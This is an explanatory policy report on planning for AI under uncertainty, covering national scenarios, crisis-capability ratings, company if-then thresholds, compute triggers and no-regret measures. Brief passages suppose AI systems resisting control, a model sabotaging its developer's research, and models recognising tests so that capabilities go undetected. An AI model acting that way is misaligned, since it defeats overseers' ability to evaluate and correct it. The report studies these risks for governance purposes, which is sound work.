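- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of thinking.

The OECD's researchers rate each future on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. They assign no probabilities to the four futures and think the evidence cannot rule out any of them. The experts' forecasts for 2030 fell in the range of slower or continued progress, but the experts had little confidence in them.

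The British government published its second set of AI scenarios in June 2026. For the first set, in 2023, officials picked five important uncertainties and two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The second set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), keeps this approach and treats job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty.

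| Scenario | What AI can do | Rollout and jobs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of thinking tasks | Wide use but little autonomy; few job losses | Most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Significant use; considerable job losses | Widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most thinking tasks | People stay involved; many new jobs | Mostly secure, with shared standards |
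| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | People pushed out of most tasks; profits go abroad | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all thinking tasks | Widespread job losses | AI systems resist control |

The British set is more useful for testing policies because it separates AI's capability from its rollout and effects. For example, a retraining fund that depends on a payroll tax might do well in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but many more people would need the fund while payrolls shrank and profits went overseas. A set of futures that differed only in capability would not reveal this weakness.

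Unlike the British scenarios, the OECD set includes a future in which AI progress stops. Even in the British Slow Burn scenario, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than in 2026. A department that tested an expensive programme only against the British scenarios would not learn how much money it would waste if AI stalled. A stall looks less likely than it did, but a robustness test should still include it.

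Neither set of scenarios recommends anything. The British scenarios leave out British government action so that departments can add their own policies and see what happens. The Government Office for Science warns that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more widely, although law, culture or high prices could prevent this.

### From scenarios to a list of things to prepare

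Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They object to the usual method of ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. Influenza ranked first on Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

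They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions (binary axes) and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many actors had the dangerous ability, and whether AI acted without human approval. Three questions give eight combinations, so four kinds of crisis should give 32 scenarios. The published library has 28 by one count and 29 by another, so a few combinations apparently have no scenario.

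This procedure is meant to stop planners from choosing only scenarios that already worry them. The United States once used 15 scenarios for emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the list of things to prepare.

Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 response capabilities. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, raters first answer three questions, which act as gates:

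- Does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Each scenario's severity also has a three-point scale, from national to existential.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The table shows how the five rules in the study would treat two invented cases. In the first, coordinating ministries helps somewhat in a national crisis and has few side effects. In the second, cutting off a model changes the course of an existential crisis and has significant but not severe side effects. Neither measure has a substitute.

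| Rule | What a capability must do to pass | Coordinate ministries | Cut off a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects | pass | pass |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | fail | pass |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, with low side effects | pass | fail |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute | pass | pass |
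| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing rule in an existential crisis | fail | pass |

Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. The "no-regret" rule is looser than its name suggests, because it ranks capabilities by how often they help, without counting the cost of preparing them. A true no-regret measure has benefits that exceed its costs in every future considered.

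Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. If this result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it is willing to take. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination was useful in most crises but hardly ever enough to end one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing deployed models scored 0.32, or about nine in 28.

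The results also suggest that governments can't improvise much in a crisis, because all but one of the rated capabilities generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities at once, so a government missing just one might still fail. Biological and cyber crises were easier because existing agencies could handle more of the response. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and checking which contacts officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators.

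These results are provisional, as the researchers stress. They did the rating themselves and rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The pilot covered about a fifth of the 1,820 possible combinations of capability and scenario (65 × 28). Some of the other 52 capabilities could easily outrank those now ranked highest.

The agreement between the rules is also less impressive than it looks, because four of the five accept any capability that is at least partly effective and so tend to favour the same ones. The fifth, which has a stricter standard, produced a different winner. Broad capabilities also have an advantage, because almost any crisis calls for "mobilising institutions", while few call for a particular kind of containment. If the researchers had divided mobilisation into five narrower tasks, each might have scored lower.

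Mengesha and colleagues also compared their library of crises with the five British scenarios and found that each crisis could occur in at least two. They take this as a sign that the need to prepare is robust. But two out of five is a weak standard, and they acknowledge that their crises fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The case for preparing is stronger when the preparation requires few resources, as naming a lead institution does.

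### Why AI is harder to plan for than a river

The Colorado planners disagreed about how much water would come, but they had a model of how 12 reservoirs would store and release it. Nobody has a comparable model of how a testing law would change what AI companies build and where they sell it. Analysts can run several rival models, which at least shows what each side's beliefs imply. Mengesha and colleagues used raters' judgments instead of a simulation. That is reasonable when no good simulation exists, but it moves the disagreement into the ratings, where it is harder to see.

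Testing a plan against many futures also gives no protection against one that nobody listed. In the invented example, the last plan succeeded in all 27 futures, but only because the list left out developers that refuse voluntary tests and also leave if the law requires the tests. Adding this response creates nine more futures, and every plan in the table fails in all nine. Asking a plan's critics to write some of the futures would help, since they have the best reason to think of such cases.

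Unlike rivers, companies and other countries respond to plans. A developer that knows which test result will bring restrictions may train its model to avoid that result, and a country may speed up when it sees a rival slow down. Analysts can include such reactions among the uncertainties, as RAND did with insurers and future Congresses, but opponents who study the finished plan for weak points are much harder to include.

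AI can also change faster than the analysis can be done. The OECD's scenarios rely on information up to October 2025. The scenario in which progress stalls assumed that time horizons on software tasks would level off at about four and a half hours, twice the 137 minutes of the best model at the time. The paper appeared in February 2026, the same month that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On this measure, that scenario, one of four, was out of date on publication, though progress could still stall in other abilities. Britain's first scenarios dated from 2023, were published in 2025 and needed replacing in 2026.

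More frequent reviews would help. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework for public bodies, with reviews every three or six months, that is meant to remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Nobody has tested it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would still more than triple between six-monthly reviews. A small exercise that officials can repeat in a week may therefore be more useful than an elaborate one that takes two years.

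Lempert, who helped develop RDM, has an answer to the complaint that nobody can model such a future. In *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025), he writes that experts will be as surprised as everyone else, so they should stop trying to predict what will happen and help people find policies that turn out well whatever happens. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), he adds that people should manage uncertainty through their choices, without relying on science to remove all of it. He also hopes the process can repair broken conversations between experts, officials and the public.

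No plan in the 36-future example always succeeds, so "whatever happens" is an overstatement. But the approach could improve the British argument over testing. Metreweli and Reynolds would only have to agree that developers could leave, not on how likely that is. They would then add it to the list of possible futures and look for a law that works if developers stay and does little damage if they threaten to go.

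## Can governments decide now what will trigger action later?

Even if Metreweli and Reynolds agreed on a law with reserve powers, the government would still have to decide when to use them. An if-then commitment makes that decision in advance. It is a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system shows a stated capability. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can both accept the promise, because the second group expects it to require little beyond the tests.

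### How an if-then commitment works

The commitment needs a capability to watch for, a test for it, a measure to take if a model has it, and someone with the duty and power to carry that out. An introduction to the idea from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The capability is giving advice good enough that a malicious novice would have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe with such a weapon. The novice might have a college education, six months and $50,000, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. If a model can give such advice, its developer may offer it only where determined users reliably fail to get that advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer should delay release if these safeguards are not ready.

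The test is the hardest part. Testing directly whether a model helps novices make a weapon would mean making one, so researchers can instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. This is slow and needs many people. If each novice had a 10% chance of succeeding with a model's help, a group of 20 would still all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). It would take 29 failures in a row to bring that figure below 5%. At the recent pace, the best models would gain another seven points on Epoch AI's index during a six-month study.

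Most testers therefore ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, while one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

Transformer credits the idea to METR, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the British government, among others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its first proponents had nation states in mind, but companies adopted it first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published similar frameworks, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

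### How companies changed their thresholds

Under its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The promise had some effect. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of safeguards, which include software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons. That month it also narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor.

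In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

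Williams and Freund say another of Anthropic's reasons was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a line, because doing so could force it to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would break, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

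The most awkward change concerned AI that does AI research. The old policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced it with a higher threshold, at which AI would fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic made this change just as its models were getting close to the old threshold, though it had not simply avoided the subject, since it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

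OpenAI also loosened its framework. It had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the April 2025 version, it may release a "high" risk model with adequate safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now addresses it through rules on how people may use its models.

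One of OpenAI's thresholds did have an effect in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for a critical model even during development. A company that acts when it "cannot rule out" a danger will act earlier than one that waits for proof, but it will also have more false alarms.

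### When a trigger comes too late

Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and the government starts work when it sees a warning sign in a model's test results. If the dangerous capability arrives nine months after the sign, as the government expects, the country will go three months without the safeguard, even though everyone followed the plan. The government needs to act on a sign that appears at least 12 months before the capability does.

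Earlier signs produce more false alarms, because progress can stall before the danger arrives. Suppose a government watches for 100 possible dangers, of which 20 prove real. The late sign appears in all 20 real cases and five harmless ones. The early sign appears in those 25 cases and 25 more harmless ones. Each safeguard costs £50 million, including £10 million for the first three months of design and hiring.

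| When the government acts | Total cost of safeguards | Months without protection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Builds at the late sign | £1,250 million | 60 |
| Builds at the early sign | £2,500 million | 0 |
| Designs at the early sign, builds the rest at the late sign | £1,500 million | 0 |

Building everything at the early sign costs £1,250 million more than waiting for the late sign, so it is worthwhile if a month without protection costs more than about £21 million on average. Splitting the work costs only £250 million more, so it is worthwhile if a month without protection costs more than about £4 million. A government can therefore tolerate many false alarms if the first step is cheap.

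In practice it would need a wider margin, because nine months is only an average and the danger will sometimes arrive sooner. Infrequent testing also shortens the warning, since a government that tests every six months may discover the sign six months late, when only three months remain. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed tests.

The warning time also depends on how fast capabilities improve. At 14 index points a year, nine months of progress is 10.5 points. If the pace doubled, models would gain those points in four and a half months. A trigger set at a fixed score should therefore allow for the fastest plausible pace. Anthropic's first policy tried something similar by requiring a safety margin for a sixfold increase in the scale of its models. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish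 this margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

### What to watch

The best trigger would be visible early, closely tied to the danger and hard to manipulate, but none of the usual candidates has all three qualities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares possible thresholds by how early and how easily each can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the measurement. The table applies similar tests to four possible triggers.

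| Trigger | How early | How reliable | How easy to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) | Before training | A weak guide to danger | Developers can stay just below the line, though data centres could help check |
| Test scores | After training, before release | The most direct guide, if the tests are good | Developers can test half-heartedly, but outsiders with access can repeat the tests |
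| Reported incidents | After something goes wrong | Good evidence of real problems, but many go unreported | Companies can stay silent |
| Economic use | After release, as use spreads | Shows how many people a failure could affect, but says little about misuse | Hard to hide for a large online service, but nobody can count all the users of an open-weight model |

Laws mostly use training compute as the trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶. The vetoed SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million.

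Compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer knows in advance which duties will apply, and the government can impose duties that begin before the model exists. A test score comes too late to trigger a rule about how a developer should handle its training data.

But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The last figure is below the EU's threshold, so the law would miss some dangerous models. Meanwhile, companies will spend more on training, which will push many models without any dangerous ability over the threshold.

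Developers can also get more from a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count. Another problem is how to count the computing power used when a company trains a small model on a larger model's answers.

The EU has partly prepared for this. Its regulator can also consider evidence such as test results and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a panel of scientists can alert it to models below the compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute, if at all, only as an easy-to-apply first filter. It could determine which developers must submit to tests, and the results could determine what else they must do. Incident reports can later reveal what the tests missed, but AI companies may be no better at reporting than doctors, who often fail to report vaccine reactions even when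 the law requires it.

Someone other than the developer should also check which models are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York AI rule that had little effect because it let companies decide whether it applied to them.

### Triggers set by date

Laws can set dates for action, which don't depend on anyone noticing a warning sign. A review date requires someone to reconsider the law, and a sunset clause ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers can also let officials update a definition, such as the 10²⁵ line, without passing a new law.

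The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the law's compute threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and leaves the legislature to make them. The European method should be faster, but it makes it easier for officials to loosen the rule quietly if companies press them.

These clauses do not reliably lead to real revision. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, but it made 14 of them permanent when it renewed them in 2006. When another expiry date prompted a vote in 2015, Congress did make a substantial change, ending the government's bulk collection of phone records. But the reason to change the law came from Edward Snowden's leak, which had exposed the programme and started two years of public argument.

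The first full review of the Thames flood plan brought a deadline forward by 15 years. The reviewers had new evidence because the planners had been monitoring ten indicators. Legislators sometimes revise laws without any deadline. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times as evidence of new threats appeared. So a review clause for AI is probably much more useful if the same law requires someone to collect and publish evidence before the review.

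Yearly reviews may also be too slow. A government could instead review its thresholds whenever the best index score has risen by ten points, or after a year if that comes first. This would mean a review about every eight and a half months at the recent pace, or about every four months if the pace doubled.

Companies revise their policies much faster than legislatures revise laws. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as its current policy. That version took effect in July 2026 and is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Some revisions clarified wording or strengthened oversight, while others weakened commitments. A government could make its own rules easier to tighten than to loosen, for instance by letting officials lower a compute threshold but requiring a vote to raise it.

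### Who decides that a line has been crossed?

Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about a threshold can block action, as it has in climate negotiations, and that nobody can reliably confirm that an AI model has crossed one. This problem soon arose with Anthropic's new threshold for automated research. The company would meet it if AI plausibly accounted for much of a doubling in the pace of progress and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

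*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the dispute in detail. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been met. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, citing its forecast for future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence behind it.

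Small differences in wording can greatly change when such a threshold is crossed. The February version left it unclear whether AI had to double the pace of progress or only researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. She roughly estimates that sustaining twice the old pace takes a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity. If she is even roughly right, Anthropic would have doubled productivity much earlier than it doubled the pace of progress.

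Crossing the line had few definite consequences. The policy commits Anthropic to pursue goals such as keeping central records of all critical development work, but the company does not treat the goals themselves as binding. Anthropic chose to slow down, although the policy did not require it. On 30 November its head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

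A government can prevent some of these disputes by naming in advance who will judge the evidence and what will happen if the evidence is unclear. For example, if testers could not rule out a dangerous capability within 60 days, the developer might have to treat the model as dangerous until there was better evidence. The first measure should be mild, such as tighter security, because some alarms will be false. Testers should also publish how they measured the starting point, since others cannot verify a doubling without that information.

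### Commercial pressure and dangers without warning

Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, warned in his 2024 introduction for the Carnegie Endowment that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also suggested "escape clauses" that would release a company from its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if three companies each promise to stop only while the others do, one company's refusal releases the other two.

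A law could hold every company in a country to the same threshold and give the decision to someone who does not profit from the model. Amodei now wants something like this. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day he announced the delay, so investors evidently did not punish the company for slowing down, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

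A law cannot remove the pressure from foreign rivals, and a government that fears losing investment may be as reluctant as a company to announce that a line has been crossed. It also needs the means to act. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states must know well before a line is crossed who will respond, and with what legal powers, expertise and money. If Parliament has to pass a law after the warning sign appears, the process will take much longer than the 12 months in the earlier example.

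Some dangers will give no usable warning. A capability may appear suddenly, or testers may miss it because the model recognises the test. Other harms, such as the gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI, build up through many small incidents and never cross an obvious threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's introduction accepts that if-then commitments are poorly suited to these gradual harms, and that governments may do better to watch for them and respond as they appear. But if a sudden danger leaves three months to respond and the safeguard takes 12 months to build, the government has to start before any sign of the danger appears. Spending money that early will be easier to justify for safeguards that would be useful even if the danger never came.

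## Which measures are worth taking however fast AI advances?

A true no-regret measure is worth taking under every AI forecast, so a government can adopt it without deciding which forecast to believe. Governments need a filter like this because there are so many proposals to choose from. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists more than 2,200 proposed measures from 47 frameworks.

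People often use the label "no-regret" loosely, to include measures that would do slightly worse than waiting in some futures. In the invented table of policies for three futures, building capacity scored one point less than waiting if AI levelled off and 30 points more if it advanced rapidly. As with insurance, it is often worth accepting a small loss in one case for protection in another.

### Radical optionality

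Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, set out an ambitious programme of this kind. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, and they want governments to avoid strict regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
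- Nobody knows what such AI could do, what risks and benefits it would bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the AI exists.

Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption, and in a shorter article Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years. The argument depends heavily on lead time, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month could accept the other three assumptions and still wait.

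They reject leaving AI to the market, because hardly anyone would let private buyers own nuclear weapons, whatever they think of the rules for nuclear power stations. They also reject detailed rules written in advance. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Their programme has six main parts:

- Frontier developers report test results, incidents and security measures to a government agency, and publish what they can without revealing trade secrets.
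- The law protects employees who warn the government of serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law.
- Governments test models themselves and support independent testers.
- Regulators, not legislatures, define which models count as frontier models, so that they can update the definition quickly.
- Governments help developers protect model weights and research secrets from theft.
- Agencies hire more technical experts than they currently need.

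The programme is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost "a thousand times over". For a £100 million programme, this would require an average benefit of £2 trillion whenever the programme helped. They don't show that a few more testers would make that much difference. Their argument would also justify every other programme with a 5% chance of helping, so a minister could not use it to decide which to fund first.

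A more modest claim would be enough to justify the programme. With a 5% chance of helping, it pays for itself if it prevents an average of £2 billion of harm when it does help. That is a fifth of the cost of the disaster in the earlier testing-law example.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar measures, although their forecast is very different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals as a speculative risk.

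Narayanan and Kapoor's main strategy is resilience, which means taking steps before harm occurs to limit the damage it does. They call three kinds of measures "no regret": protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press; building expertise and openness; and direct defences such as early warning systems. They don't include promoting competition and open-weight models, because these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing both cautiously, while preparing to change course.

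They oppose "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. The methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, whereas nuclear inspectors can control enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to obtain. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimated that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most.

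They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. Suppose a restriction on models stops 95% of would-be attackers. Three separate defences against the attacks themselves, each stopping 70%, would together let through 2.7% (0.3³), about half as many as the restriction. If someone leaks the model, the restriction stops nobody, but if one defence fails, the other two still stop 91%. This calculation assumes that the defences work independently, but a capable model might help an attacker get past all three.

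Kapoor and Narayanan would add defences against biological attacks at the steps that come after an attacker has the information. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. To protect against hacking, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws. They point out that software far better than people at finding flaws has been freely available for years, and that defenders made good use of it, partly because they had better access than attackers to the systems they were checking.

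As described earlier, they call government intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts activity before harm appears, burdens people who don't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They treat these as matters of degree, placing voluntary pre-release tests fairly low on the scale and considering export controls on chips modest. Yet a law requiring DNA screening would meet two of the three criteria, because it would apply before any AI-assisted attack and burden suppliers who intend no harm. The law could still be sensible because the burden is small, so the size of the burden should matter at least as much as the number of criteria met.

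They also fear that a government whose restrictions fail will keep demanding wider ones. One of their examples is only partly convincing, because lawmakers ended up narrowing the restriction. The first draft of a 1995 Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the eventual law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

A short guide that three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, also prioritizes preparation over prediction. It recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé describe the guide in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December 2026.

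A hospital that uses AI to order drugs could repair flaws in its software, keep the ordering system separate from patient records, and make sure staff can still place orders by hand. It could start without estimating the chance of an attack, although it would need some estimate to decide how much to spend. The number of organisations facing such decisions is growing quickly. According to the OECD article, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

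### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers could help governments decide how much to spend, but they usually set prices from past losses, and AI has caused few large ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

AI companies already have trouble buying enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not get as much coverage as it might need for lawsuits. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

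*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying a yearly exercise that the US Treasury runs under its terrorism insurance programme. Officials write a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate the total losses and how the industry and the government would share them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Estimated losses in another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

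Critics may object that an AI disaster is much harder to price than a bomb, because it could be global and set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the exercise might need to grow, but they argue that many of the losses would be familiar to insurers, whether or not AI caused them. They also note that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001.

In the threshold formula, the exercise would help estimate *L*, the loss from failing to act, but not *p*, the probability of harm. It could still be good value. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. If a $240 billion disaster had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the average loss would be $240 million a year. A $5 million exercise would pay for itself if it led to precautions that reduced this loss by about 2%, not counting the cost of the precautions.

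Insurers would also bear some of the cost. More than 700 may have taken part in 2017, and if each spent $20,000 on staff time, the total would be at least $14 million. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, but this is less certain, because insurers start from a disaster that has already happened, and an official estimate of $240 billion may frighten people more than the story did.

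### Agreement without a shared forecast

Winter and Bullock take seriously the possibility that AI will transform society within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. But all four want incident reporting and more disclosure from developers, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. Casper and colleagues' information rules overlap with this list, and the state capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues ranked highest would also need expert staff.

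Winter and Bullock hope these measures, such as incident reports, could give early warning of a model that threatens national security. Narayanan and Kapoor hope the same measures will provide better evidence of how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, which they think researchers know strikingly little about.

They disagree, however, about restricting models. Winter and Bullock want regulators to be ready to do so if a grave danger appears, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think concentrating AI in a few companies would usually increase the danger. They could therefore support the same reporting law but disagree about what to do with the reports.

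When people with very different forecasts of AI progress support the same measure, its value probably doesn't depend on which forecast is right. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the measure works, because they may share a mistaken belief, such as that officials will read and understand any reports it produces.

### Which measures are really no-regret?

The table applies the no-regret test to the main proposals.

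| Measure | Main costs, and who pays | If AI stalls | If AI advances rapidly | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to government | Staff time at a few developers | Records ordinary failures | Gives early warning if officials act on it | Officials could leak secrets or favour a company |
| Whistleblower protection | Occasional lawsuits, for developers | Exposes ordinary dangers | Can reveal problems before release | Employees could take trade secrets |
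| Testing and technical hiring | Salaries and computing power, for taxpayers | Mostly redundant | Very useful if already in place | Officials could use results as a pretext |
| Definitions that regulators can update | Uncertainty for smaller developers | Little use | Keeps the rules on the right models | Regulators could extend their own power |
| Security of model weights | Equipment and staff, for developers and taxpayers | Prevents commercial theft | Buys time before others get the model | Security agencies could gain influence over developers |
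| Repairs to public services' software | Large bills for public bodies and utilities | Prevents ordinary hacking | Useful, but may come too late | Little |
| DNA screening | Checks and delays, for suppliers and laboratories | Helps against attacks without AI | Adds a barrier that better advice doesn't remove | Officials could obstruct research |
| Pricing hypothetical disasters | Staff time, for government and insurers | Helps plan for other disasters | Helps set priorities, but needs frequent updates | Companies could use high estimates to seek subsidies |

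Software repairs, DNA screening and whistleblower protection come closest to being no-regret measures, because they reduce dangers that exist without advanced AI. But even these are no-regret only up to a certain level of spending, so a government that calls "better cybersecurity" no-regret also has to say how much it will spend. Suppose hacking costs hospitals £200 million a year, and £20 million of repairs would halve the loss. Those repairs are worth doing whatever happens to AI. Another £100 million would halve the remaining loss, saving £50 million, so it is worth spending only if AI more than doubles the original damage.

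Testing and technical hiring are insurance, and Winter and Bullock accept that most of their programme would be redundant if progress levelled off and transformative AI were clearly not coming. Governments could reduce the waste by giving testers useful work in the meantime, such as checking the AI systems that hospitals and ministries want to buy. This would also keep their skills up to date, since a team trained on today's models and then left idle may be of little help in five years.

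Governments would also struggle to recruit the staff, since private pay can be many times higher. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of outside experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. Britain's testing institute gets about ten times as much money as the American one, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

A reporting requirement costs less. Winter and Bullock calculate that under a rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. Counting emails understates the cost, because someone has to prepare the contents, and officials have to store them securely and study them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that independent audits would cost more. But these costs are all tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

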